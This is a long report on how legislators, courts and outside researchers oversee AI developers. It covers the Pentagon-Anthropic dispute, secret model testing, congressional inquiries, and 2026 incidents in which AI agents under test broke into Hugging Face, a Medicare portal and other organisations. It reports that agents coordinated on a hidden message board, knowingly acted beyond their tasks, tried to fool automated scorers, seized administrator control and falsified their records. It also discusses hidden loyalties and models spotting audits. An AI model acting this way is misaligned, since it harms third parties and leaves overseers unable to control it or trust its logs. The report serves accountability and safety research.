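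The staff published the report on Section 702 in April 2026, with Williams as the only board member named in it. It found that recent reforms had improved compliance and warned that the FBI might now be searching for Americans' information too rarely. The ACLU's Kia Hamadanchy called it the product of a single member hostile to civil liberties. The board replied that it was following rules that a full quorum had adopted in 2024. The report's findings could be correct, but one member appointed by the president's party can't provide the disagreement that made the board's earlier findings credible. The board has been close to collapse before. By December 2016 it was preparing to work without a quorum, which the public learned from emails that The Intercept obtained through an information request and reported in *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017).

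The overseers would also probably have to use AI models from the same few companies that supply the agencies. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman worry about "secret loyalties", or models trained to favour a particular person or institution, and suggest that such a model might overlook intelligence that incriminated whomever it favoured. Executive agencies buy these companies' products and control their export licences, so they could put pressure on them. There is no public evidence that any model in government use has such a loyalty, but the researchers note that no independent party checks for one, and they want Congress to set up its own testing team.

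### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The best public view of how the US government bargains over secret uses of AI comes from its dispute with Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has had a version called Claude Gov since March 2025. Anthropic's terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, weapons that kill without a human decision). In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but refused to drop those two.

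Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, argued by email from December 2025 to March 2026 over the term "all lawful uses". Outsiders know what they wrote because the emails are in a court file, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail. Amodei wrote that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance, and that Claude could not yet handle autonomous killing reliably. His first point matters because "all lawful uses" is only as strict a limit as the government's own reading of the law, which may be secret. The NSA collected Americans' phone records for years under a reading that an appeals court later rejected.

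On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from the department and its contractors, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic publicly refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic sued in two courts.

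In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. The Pentagon gave its reasons in a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memo relied on the claim that Anthropic had a back door into its models after delivery, but the government dropped that claim during the case. In September a Washington appeals court voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority accepted that Claude might refuse a task during an operation and that the law did not require bad intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News'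 *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, and in November the government urged it not to (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

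The lawsuits exposed the negotiation and made the government defend its reasons, but they did not reveal what the Pentagon has done with Claude. Anthropic may not know either. Judge Lin found that the company cannot directly see how the department uses its model and has no technical way to enforce the contract. Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. The developer's staff, who have been the main source of leaks about AI companies, therefore know little about government misuse. The people who could leak are officials and contractors with security clearances.

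The few facts about actual use are hard to reconcile. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays an Al Jazeera report that Claude played a part in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The appeals court relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms, while Amodei has said the company never objected to a particular operation. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* notes that the Pentagon says it doesn't intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A better analyst with the same documents could not tell who is right, because the records needed to settle the question are in the Pentagon's systems.

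The dispute also became public only because one company said no. Anthropic had an obvious injury, which made standing easy to establish, and it could pay for two lawsuits at once. Hegseth told its representatives that the department had other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If those vendors accepted the "any lawful use" clause that his January 2026 memo requires in AI contracts, they have no reason to sue, and their emails will stay private.

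### The secret tests of new models

In August 2026 the White House said it had finished a framework for testing powerful AI models before release, but would not say what was in it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials also would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The executive order behind it, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June, orders a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order separately calls for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, on terms that include nondisclosure. It does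 not say that the framework itself must be classified, though the whole arrangement has commonly been described that way.

The case for classifying the tests is strong. A published list of the attacks a model can carry out would help criminals choose a model, and developers could train on published test questions, which would make the results meaningless. Keeping the framework secret is harder to justify, since it presumably sets out what companies have to do. In September it was still unpublished, and neither the government nor the developers had to release results or say who had taken part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", but outsiders could not check whether the reviewers had found anything alarming.

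Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects the secrecy to reinforce itself. Once the important findings are classified, only people with clearance can claim to understand the risks, and the intelligence agencies can argue that they alone should handle them. He accepts that the security worries are real, and that a developer's assurance that misuse is unlikely won't satisfy an intelligence official. But he would keep civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators involved so that the knowledge isn't concentrated in one place. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* makes the related point that oversight is fragile when it depends on a cooperative president. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order in his first week back in office, and the next president could do the same to this one.

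The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has asked the White House to publish the framework. If the White House keeps refusing, a Freedom of Information Act request might be worth trying. The Act does not cover the president's closest staff, but it does cover the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, which the order assigned to do the work. A request for test results would almost certainly fail, but a request for the framework would have a better chance unless it has also been classified.

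## What legislators can find out

A committee of Congress can order the officials who wrote the secret testing framework to hand it over, without a Freedom of Information request or an injured plaintiff. The Supreme Court requires only that an inquiry serve a legislative purpose, such as deciding whether the country needs a new law, and almost any question about AI safety would pass that test. But the committee's majority has to want the answer, and then has to get it from people who would rather not give it.

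### From a letter to a contempt vote

Most inquiries start with a letter. Any member can send one, and the recipient can ignore it. Recipients have more reason to answer a committee chair, and to answer truthfully, because the chair might follow the letter with a subpoena and because a false answer to an official committee investigation is a federal crime even if it isn't given under oath. That law probably doesn't cover a false answer to a group of minority members, like the House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI in August 2026.

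House rules normally give each member five minutes with a witness at public hearings, so an executive who talks slowly may face only two or three real questions from each member. Stalling is harder in long private sessions, like the one with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, though a witness could still say he didn't recall.

If someone defies a subpoena, the House or Senate can hold that person in contempt and try to enforce the subpoena in three ways. It can have its own officer arrest the person, which neither chamber has done since the 1930s. It can ask the Justice Department to prosecute, but the department may decline, and usually does when the president told the witness to refuse. Or it can ask a court to order the person to comply, which takes time. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House lawyer, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021, after a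 different president had taken office. House subpoenas also lapse every two years, when a new Congress begins.

A determined committee chair can quickly begin to compel testimony. *Fauci Subpoenaed After Release of New Documents* (Stieber, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Senator Rand Paul subpoenaed Anthony Fauci, the former infectious diseases official, on the same day Paul announced that Fauci had declined to testify voluntarily. Fauci then refused to answer questions, and Paul put a contempt motion to his committee, a step that punishes a refusal but doesn't produce the answers. In Rev's transcript, *Fauci Contempt Vote*, Paul argues that a federal pardon had left Fauci no grounds for refusing.

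The best precedent for a legislative investigation of an AI developer is the Senate's inquiry into Backpage, a classified advertising site that carried advertisements for prostitution. A Senate subcommittee subpoenaed its chief executive in October 2015. When he refused to comply, the Senate voted 96–0 to take him to court, and in August 2016 a judge ordered the company to hand over its files. The subcommittee's report, published in January 2017, showed that Backpage had automatically deleted words suggesting that a child was for sale and then published the advertisements. Readers of the site could not have known about the deletions. Even with unanimous support in the Senate vote, the inquiry took fifteen months.

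Committees also claim that they don't have to respect attorney-client privilege, although the Supreme Court suggested in 2020 that witnesses keep it. A committee could therefore demand the messages that Judge Stein let OpenAI withhold, in which lawyers discussed deleted datasets, but OpenAI would probably go to court again.

### Reading secrets into the record

The Constitution protects members of Congress from both lawsuits and prosecution for what they say in Congress. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection in 1971, when he read from the Pentagon Papers at a meeting of his subcommittee on public buildings and put thousands of pages into its record. The next year, the Supreme Court ruled that the protection covered Gravel and the aide who helped him at the meeting, but not their arrangement to have a private publisher print the papers.

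A senator with a leaked safety report from an AI developer could read it out in session, and the company couldn't sue him over trade secrets. Posting the report on social media would be riskier, because the Supreme Court held in 1979 that this immunity doesn't cover a senator's press releases and newsletters. The senator's immunity wouldn't protect the employee who leaked the report.

### The Hugging Face inquiries

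On 9 September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He chairs the disaster management subcommittee of Paul's committee, but he began with a letter instead of a subpoena. It contained 16 questions, to be answered by 1 October. He asked why OpenAI had kept testing after seeing signs of "rogue AI activity". He also asked for a list of every time since the company's founding that its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026).

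These were good questions, because the outside researchers OpenAI had let in for six days could not answer them. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) explains that they had mostly studied one week in July and had not established when OpenAI learned what its agents were doing. Hawley complained that they couldn't query the internal model behind 95% of the attack activity. But he also cited their work as evidence that OpenAI "knew that the AI agents were exhibiting rogue behavior" and carried on. Proving what managers knew, and when, would require their internal messages. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company had already investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

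House Democrats had already used a letter to get records that they had no power to demand. OpenAI sent them some of its logs of the incident on 31 August. Greg Casar, who had led the request, told Altman that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was not public release.

Mother Jones called Hawley's Hugging Face probe a mild concession to public anger. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, so it isn't neutral, but its scepticism has some support. Hawley had demanded documents from OpenAI about the risks to teenagers a year earlier, as Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Probed Over Risks to Teen Safety After Senate Testimony* (2025) reported. He had opened his investigation of Meta the month before that. The Hugging Face probe does not appear to have produced a public report by early December 2026. When the Democrats take over the Senate in January, a new chair will decide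 whether to continue it.

Members of both parties also asked for private explanations. In early August, Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, jointly requested a briefing from OpenAI, according to MLex's *US Congress calls on OpenAI to explain AI security incident* (2026). Closed briefings are useful for discussing a security flaw that criminals could still exploit, and a company may speak more freely in one. But its staff usually don't take an oath, and there is normally no public transcript. If the company later changes its account, members may have only their notes of what it first said, and the public will learn what was said only if someone discloses it.

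### The Australian hearing

Australia's parliamentary inquiry into AI got more admissions than Congress did, but the company it questioned had already confessed. In late September 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that OpenAI's agents had broken into government websites, including a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The inquiry called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's Sam Altman declined and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, whose signature was on the company's old separation letters. The Australian Parliament can jail people for defying it, but it has no practical way to enforce that power against an executive in California.

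On 6 October Kwon apologised and told the committee that the company's response was "not good enough". He said OpenAI had waited to tell the Australian government because it wanted to understand the facts first. Staff had seen the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical people, he said, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. His most useful answer was about the portal. He agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't emailed the agency, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports. He also disclosed that OpenAI now monitored training in real time, which had let it warn New South Wales about another break-in within 48 hours.

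Kwon said OpenAI knew of no other incidents involving Australian websites, and Anthropic's Dave Orr said his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found none, but neither company gave the committee a way to check these claims.

Even so, the questioning went better than in 2024, when an Australian Senate inquiry into AI complained of large technology companies' "disappointing avoidance of this committee's questions", as quoted in TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*. Its chairman compared the evasions of Amazon, Google and Meta to a cheap magic trick, according to ScreenHub's *'Unprecedented theft'*. Those senators were asking what data the companies had used, which the companies could avoid saying. In 2026 OpenAI had reported the breach itself, so it could hardly deny it.

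The Australian Federal Police also told the inquiry in writing that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports this answer and adds that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met Altman in early September, about a week before the government learned of the breach.

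On 23 November, a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tips from the public, and the agency's security team didn't look at the message for a day and a half. Nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it. Officials then worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

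The new documents revealed more about the government's delay than about OpenAI's. They show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August and that the company sent its email on 10 September. OpenAI's internal messages from those four weeks would show who decided to wait, and whether Altman knew about the breach when he met Marles. Parliament obtained the government's messages because ministers answer to it. From OpenAI, it has Kwon's explanation, but Altman did not appear as a witness.

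The inquiry affected policy. On 10 November the government announced compulsory safety standards and a new regulator, in line with advice the committee had sent in October. The committee's final report, summarised in Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), also recommends a standing parliamentary committee on AI. Parliament's audit committee had earlier recommended something similar to oversee the government's own use of AI, according to Parliament of Australia's *Audit Committee recommends whole of government framework for AI use*. A permanent committee could recall Kwon in a year and compare his answers with his earlier ones. None of the recommendations is law yet.

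### Experts who work for Congress

Congress used to have its own technical advisers. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, and the office wrote about 750 reports on subjects from polygraphs to nuclear weapons. In 1984 Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary, wrote a paper for the office on missile defence. He had access to classified information, and he concluded that a near-perfect shield against Soviet missiles was too unlikely to base policy on. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper, and the office refused.

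A new Republican majority in Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, when it had about 140 permanent staff and cost about $22 million a year. Republicans called it slow and said that Congress could get the same advice elsewhere. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it would only need to fund the office again to revive it. The law also lets the office's board issue subpoenas by majority vote. The board has six members from each party, so a party whose members all voted for a subpoena would still need one vote from the other party.

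The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, took over some of this work. It has about 3,500 staff and a budget of about $812 million, and it set up a science and technology team in 2019. GAO has a legal right to most agencies' records, so it could ask how the Pentagon uses Claude. Enforcing that right is harder. GAO sued in 2002 for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, lost, and didn't appeal. It can examine some records of federal contractors, but it has no general right to see a private developer's safety tests or messages.

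The congressional testing team that Dillingham and colleagues propose could sit inside an existing agency or a revived Office of Technology Assessment. It would have legal authority to test the models the government uses, including the ordinary commercial versions, and would report to Congress and, where possible, to the public. It would mainly look for secret loyalties. Dillingham and colleagues point to an experiment in which auditors found a planted goal only when they had the model's weights and training data, so a team that could only ask the model questions might miss such loyalties. The team also couldn't discover why OpenAI waited four weeks to write to Australia, because that evidence is in people's messages.

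### Whether AI would make up for the missing staff

Committees have few staff who can read technical records, and AI could help them a great deal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading them at a minute each would take one full-time staff member about seven months. An AI tool could sort them overnight and pick out the few hundred that a person should read. It could also check a witness's answers during the hearing against everything the company had published, which would make five minutes of questions much more useful. Congressional offices already use commercial AI products, so none of this requires a new agency.

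But OpenAI's own search for past incidents suggests that legislators who use AI to make up for a shortage of staff could run short of money instead. The company said publicly in the autumn that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models review about 50 petabytes of data. Over a year that would come to more than $180 million, or over a fifth of GAO's budget. A committee with a specific question would need to review only a small part of the data, but one looking for a danger nobody had noticed might need to review most of it.

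The stronger objection is that Congress had AI tools throughout 2026 but lacked the records to use them on. OpenAI sent House Democrats part of what they asked for, a week late, and the Democrats could not force it to send the rest. The Republicans who could have issued a subpoena mostly wrote letters. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared a House committee, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The end of the Office of Technology Assessment also supports this objection, since Congress had the experts it needed and chose to stop paying them.

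Lack of expertise can also weaken the will to investigate, because members are reluctant to fight a company over records they don't expect to understand. AI might help with that, and so would a few engineers on the staff, but legislators have to obtain the records first. In January 2027 Democratic chairs will take over the committees with much the same staff and software as their predecessors, plus the power to subpoena. If they then obtain the messages that OpenAI withheld in 2026, it will be hard to blame the earlier failure on a lack of staff or software to read them.

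## How the AI agent break-ins of 2026 came to light

Legislators could question OpenAI in autumn 2026 only because somebody had already noticed what its agents had done. At least four developers admitted that year that their models had got into other organisations' systems. The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*, a Russian-language report, lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. There is no sign that any employee ordered these break-ins, so at first nobody knew of any wrongdoing to leak. The break-ins are the best evidence so far of how people discover dangerous model behaviour and how long that takes.

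### Two investigations of one attack

From Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack was flagged by its monitoring software, which uses a language model to separate real alarms from routine noise. Hugging Face then used AI agents to go through a log of more than 17,000 actions in hours instead of days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own computers.

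The log recorded what the attacker had done but not who it was. Hugging Face thought someone had either tricked a commercial model into helping or used an open model with no restrictions, and it reported the attack to law enforcement. The attack had actually come from a routine OpenAI test, mostly of a model the company never meant to release.

OpenAI didn't know this either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later an alert led its security staff to agents that were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, but the staff didn't connect this with the attack on Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on a third company's platform, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports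 that OpenAI realised that this was the same attack when Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled the credentials.

OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company strongly believed there had been no malicious intent.

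The two companies identified the attacker by comparing records, as Larkfield's customer would have had to do in the invented case. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server, so they might eventually have identified the attacker on their own. OpenAI was luckier, because its alert on 19 July came from agents attacking systems of its own that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out.

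### Alerts that did not stop the tests

OpenAI had earlier chances to catch the problem. Its incident report, published on 26 August, dates the first sign of trouble to the spring, when agents began leaving each other notes on an internal system meant for distributing software. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent doing this and agents reaching the internet without permission.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop. On 5 July, after the software system crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day the agents had a new message board. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood why the messages mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging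 Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

OpenAI's staff had full access to the record and had seen parts of it, but they treated the activity as a technical fault in one test and did not recognise what it meant. An outsider reading the logs would be most likely to fail at the same step, and would have far less context than the staff did.

OpenAI says that its current software for monitoring models' chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. No outsider has confirmed this, and an alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Under that rule, the tests would probably have stopped on 27 June.

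### What METR established

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, into its offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out the same day as OpenAI's report. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and took part anyway. Hugging Face could not have learned this from its own logs.

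A comment on the LessWrong copy of METR's report quotes the reasoning of one agent that called the plan malicious and stayed out. OpenAI had mainly monitored chains of thought from its staff's coding work, not from research tests, so probably nobody saw the agent's objection at the time.

METR and OpenAI disagreed about the agents' motive. OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to steal the solutions to the test. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of them had tasks impossible to solve in the permitted way. OpenAI's figures support the point about impossible tasks, since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from the 22% that no model had ever solved.

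The two reports are also hard to reconcile on whether the agents falsified their records. OpenAI wrote that no attempt it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had made the record differ from what had happened. Both statements could be true if OpenAI means that the logs still showed the agent setting up the falsification, as METR says they did. But METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and the agreed terms did not cover checking the report's claims.

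The falsified entries that METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. A court relying on such logs would need to ask whether the company or the system under investigation had tampered with them.

### What METR could not check

At first the researchers worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that these might be incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back and gave them a broader set of 1,196, some of which they already had. The researchers used the larger set to correct their account. They had thought a recurring label on the message board referred to a stage in the agents' project, and learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent organising much of the work.

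They then tested whether the new set was complete by drawing 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board that week. With a sample of 100, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. Lawyers could run the same test whenever a company holds two overlapping records, which would partly solve the completeness problem that Brundage and colleagues describe. However, both of METR's records came from OpenAI, and the agents had also exchanged some messages elsewhere.

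OpenAI chose the period METR would examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two organisations agreed on seven questions for METR to answer. The agreement excluded the messages in May, the break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, and the quality of OpenAI's response to its alerts. METR therefore could not say whether staff should have stopped the tests in June. Its researchers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data. They also could not question the unreleased model, which OpenAI said it had made inaccessible even to its own researchers. Agents had administrator control of the software system by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the message board, so METR could not rule out that they had altered the board.

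The researchers could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells to the public, do most of the reading. About 5% of the attacking agents had run on the same model. METR didn't catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed if the model had lied.

OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning, while METR's private version had over a hundred. METR says it knows of no important redactions beyond those it marked. It took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credit. It admits that its worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in the drafting, though it stands by its conclusions.

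One LessWrong reader objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets after an air crash, and to control their own report. METR regards the investigation as a good but partial precedent. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full inquiry, which would also trace the behaviour to the training that caused it, could take weeks or months.

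### The Medicare portal

The Australian break-in happened on 18 June, eight days before the period that OpenAI set for METR began. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine failed to get restricted data from one health agency, then got into the Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes it as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

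Nobody noticed the break-in for 54 days. OpenAI then reviewed billions of earlier test and training runs, and TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia 30 days later, on 10 September. Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time, 14 days after the email and 98 days after the break-in.

The Australian government had its own evidence throughout, because the agent had created a small test file on the server, according to the email that Information Age quotes. Albanese said the investigation would examine why the government's systems had missed the breach. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relies on reporting by the Guardian, says that after the warning Services Australia didn't ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, although the email had offered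 a briefing and supporting evidence.

Hugging Face caught its intruders within days and Services Australia never did, but the attack on Hugging Face was easier to notice. It involved hundreds of agents and left thousands of log entries, while a single agent got into the Services Australia portal early one morning. Hugging Face also had software that looked for odd patterns around the clock. Similar software might have flagged an unexpected file on a government server, and a small agency could run it without help from an AI developer.

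The dates also show how much a narrow investigation can miss. OpenAI already knew about the Medicare breach when METR's researchers returned to its offices on 15 August, and both reports on Hugging Face came out on 26 August. METR's agreed questions did not include whether the attack was part of a pattern of similar incidents. The public learned four weeks later that OpenAI had already found another such incident. OpenAI has since said it should have shared its preliminary findings with Australia sooner.

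### Anthropic, Google and Meta

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed its past tests and found that its models had broken into three real organisations. The break-ins, the earliest in April, happened during tests that staff had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In August, Meta acknowledged a break-in by one of its models.

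Anthropic disclosed further incidents in October. Either the July review had missed them, they happened after it, or the company had held them back. Even an honest search can miss cases, so one review by the company that holds all the records isn't enough to establish how many incidents there were.

Google's case, by contrast, became public because the Wall Street Journal found out about it. Google's Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a test in May. Google confirmed this in September, after the newspaper reported on the test. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all made admissions of their own, so Google would not have been the first to come forward. It may still have been investigating, as OpenAI said it was before it wrote to Australia.

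### How long each case took

| Break-in | When it happened | Who found or revealed it first | When the public learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, from its own monitoring | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 5 days; 10 days to identify OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, from old logs | 24 September | 98 days |
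| Anthropic models, three organisations | From April | Anthropic, from old tests | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Google's Gemini, three companies | May | The Wall Street Journal revealed it | September | About 4 months |
| Meta model | – | Meta revealed it | August | – |

No court, regulator or legislature found any of these cases. Outside researchers explained one of them but did not discover it. The victim that detected its own break-in took days to do so, while the cases found through a developer's old logs or by a reporter took months.

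The three oldest cases, from April, May and June, all became public after the Hugging Face attack, probably because the attack made people look for others. OpenAI's review of old runs, which uncovered the Medicare breach, followed directly from the attack. If Hugging Face had not noticed its intruders, OpenAI might still have started a review because of the 19 July alert in its own systems, but it would have been under less pressure to publish the results.

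These delays are short compared with the seven years that Volkswagen's software went undetected. But the table includes only break-ins that somebody found, mostly within a few months of the first serious search. It could be missing a break-in from April if the agent left little trace.

### Estimating what nobody noticed

There is a way to estimate the number of break-ins that nobody noticed, which ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose victims notice V break-ins on their own, developers find D in their logs, and B appear on both lists. If the two kinds of search are independent, victims should notice the same share of all N break-ins as of those the developers found:

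V / N = B / D, so N = V × D / B

In an invented example, if victims noticed 4 break-ins, developers found 10, and 2 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 4 × 10 / 2, or 20. The two lists contain 12 different break-ins, so about 8 would remain undiscovered. The known cases are too few for a real estimate, and perhaps only Hugging Face belongs on both lists, since OpenAI's staff had found the stolen credentials before they learned of the connection.

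Even with more cases, the estimate would probably be too low, because large, noisy attacks are easy for both sides to spot, which makes the overlap bigger than it would be if the searches were independent. The calculation also needs complete lists, and companies often don't want to publicise break-ins. Developers would have to publish every case they found, including those the victim hadn't noticed.

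Some break-ins would not appear on a developer's list. The review that uncovered the Medicare breach covered OpenAI's own training and test runs, so an agent working for a customer would show up, if anywhere, in other logs. A developer that has never searched its old runs has nothing to disclose, and outsiders could mistake its silence for a clean record. If Hugging Face's attacker had been an open model running on private computers, as the company first thought possible, no developer would have held any logs to compare with Hugging Face's.

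## Whether outsiders can detect a misaligned model by testing it

People found the AI agent break-ins of 2026 by examining what the agents had done. Testing a model could reveal a danger before it causes harm, and the tester doesn't need the developer's old logs. But a test is useful only if the tester can examine enough of the model and the model behaves in the test as it does in ordinary use.

### What each level of access allows

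Anyone with an account can send a public model questions and read its answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is too little access for a serious audit. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they mostly find the faults they think to look for. They can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter, which would matter if someone stole the weights and ran the model without the filter. A developer that knows the testers' questions can also train the model to answer those well without fixing the underlying fault.

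A tester with white-box access can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to a question push the model towards a harmful answer. She can study its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, for signs of something the answer leaves out. She can also fine-tune it (train it a little further) to see whether it has a dangerous skill that it doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues treat access to training data, code and internal test results as a separate category, because these can show which of the developer's decisions caused a fault.

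| What the outsider can examine | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | What the model does when asked | Testers find mostly what they think to ask for |
| Chain of thought | Why the model acted, and whether it suspected a test | The model may leave out its real reasons, and customers often see only a summary |
| Weights and activations | Abilities and tendencies that the answers hide | The results are hard to interpret |
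| Training data and development records | What the developer taught the model, and sometimes the cause of a fault | There is too much to read, and no single passage may be the cause |

To keep the weights from leaking, Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's machines without being able to copy the model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on evidence in AI audits, sets a lower requirement. It treats black-box access as the minimum because such access yields concrete evidence about a particular system with fewer risks than deeper access. However, one of its reasons is now less convincing. It described black-box audit results as "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice", but that guarantee fails if a model can tell that it is being audited.

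### Games with planted faults

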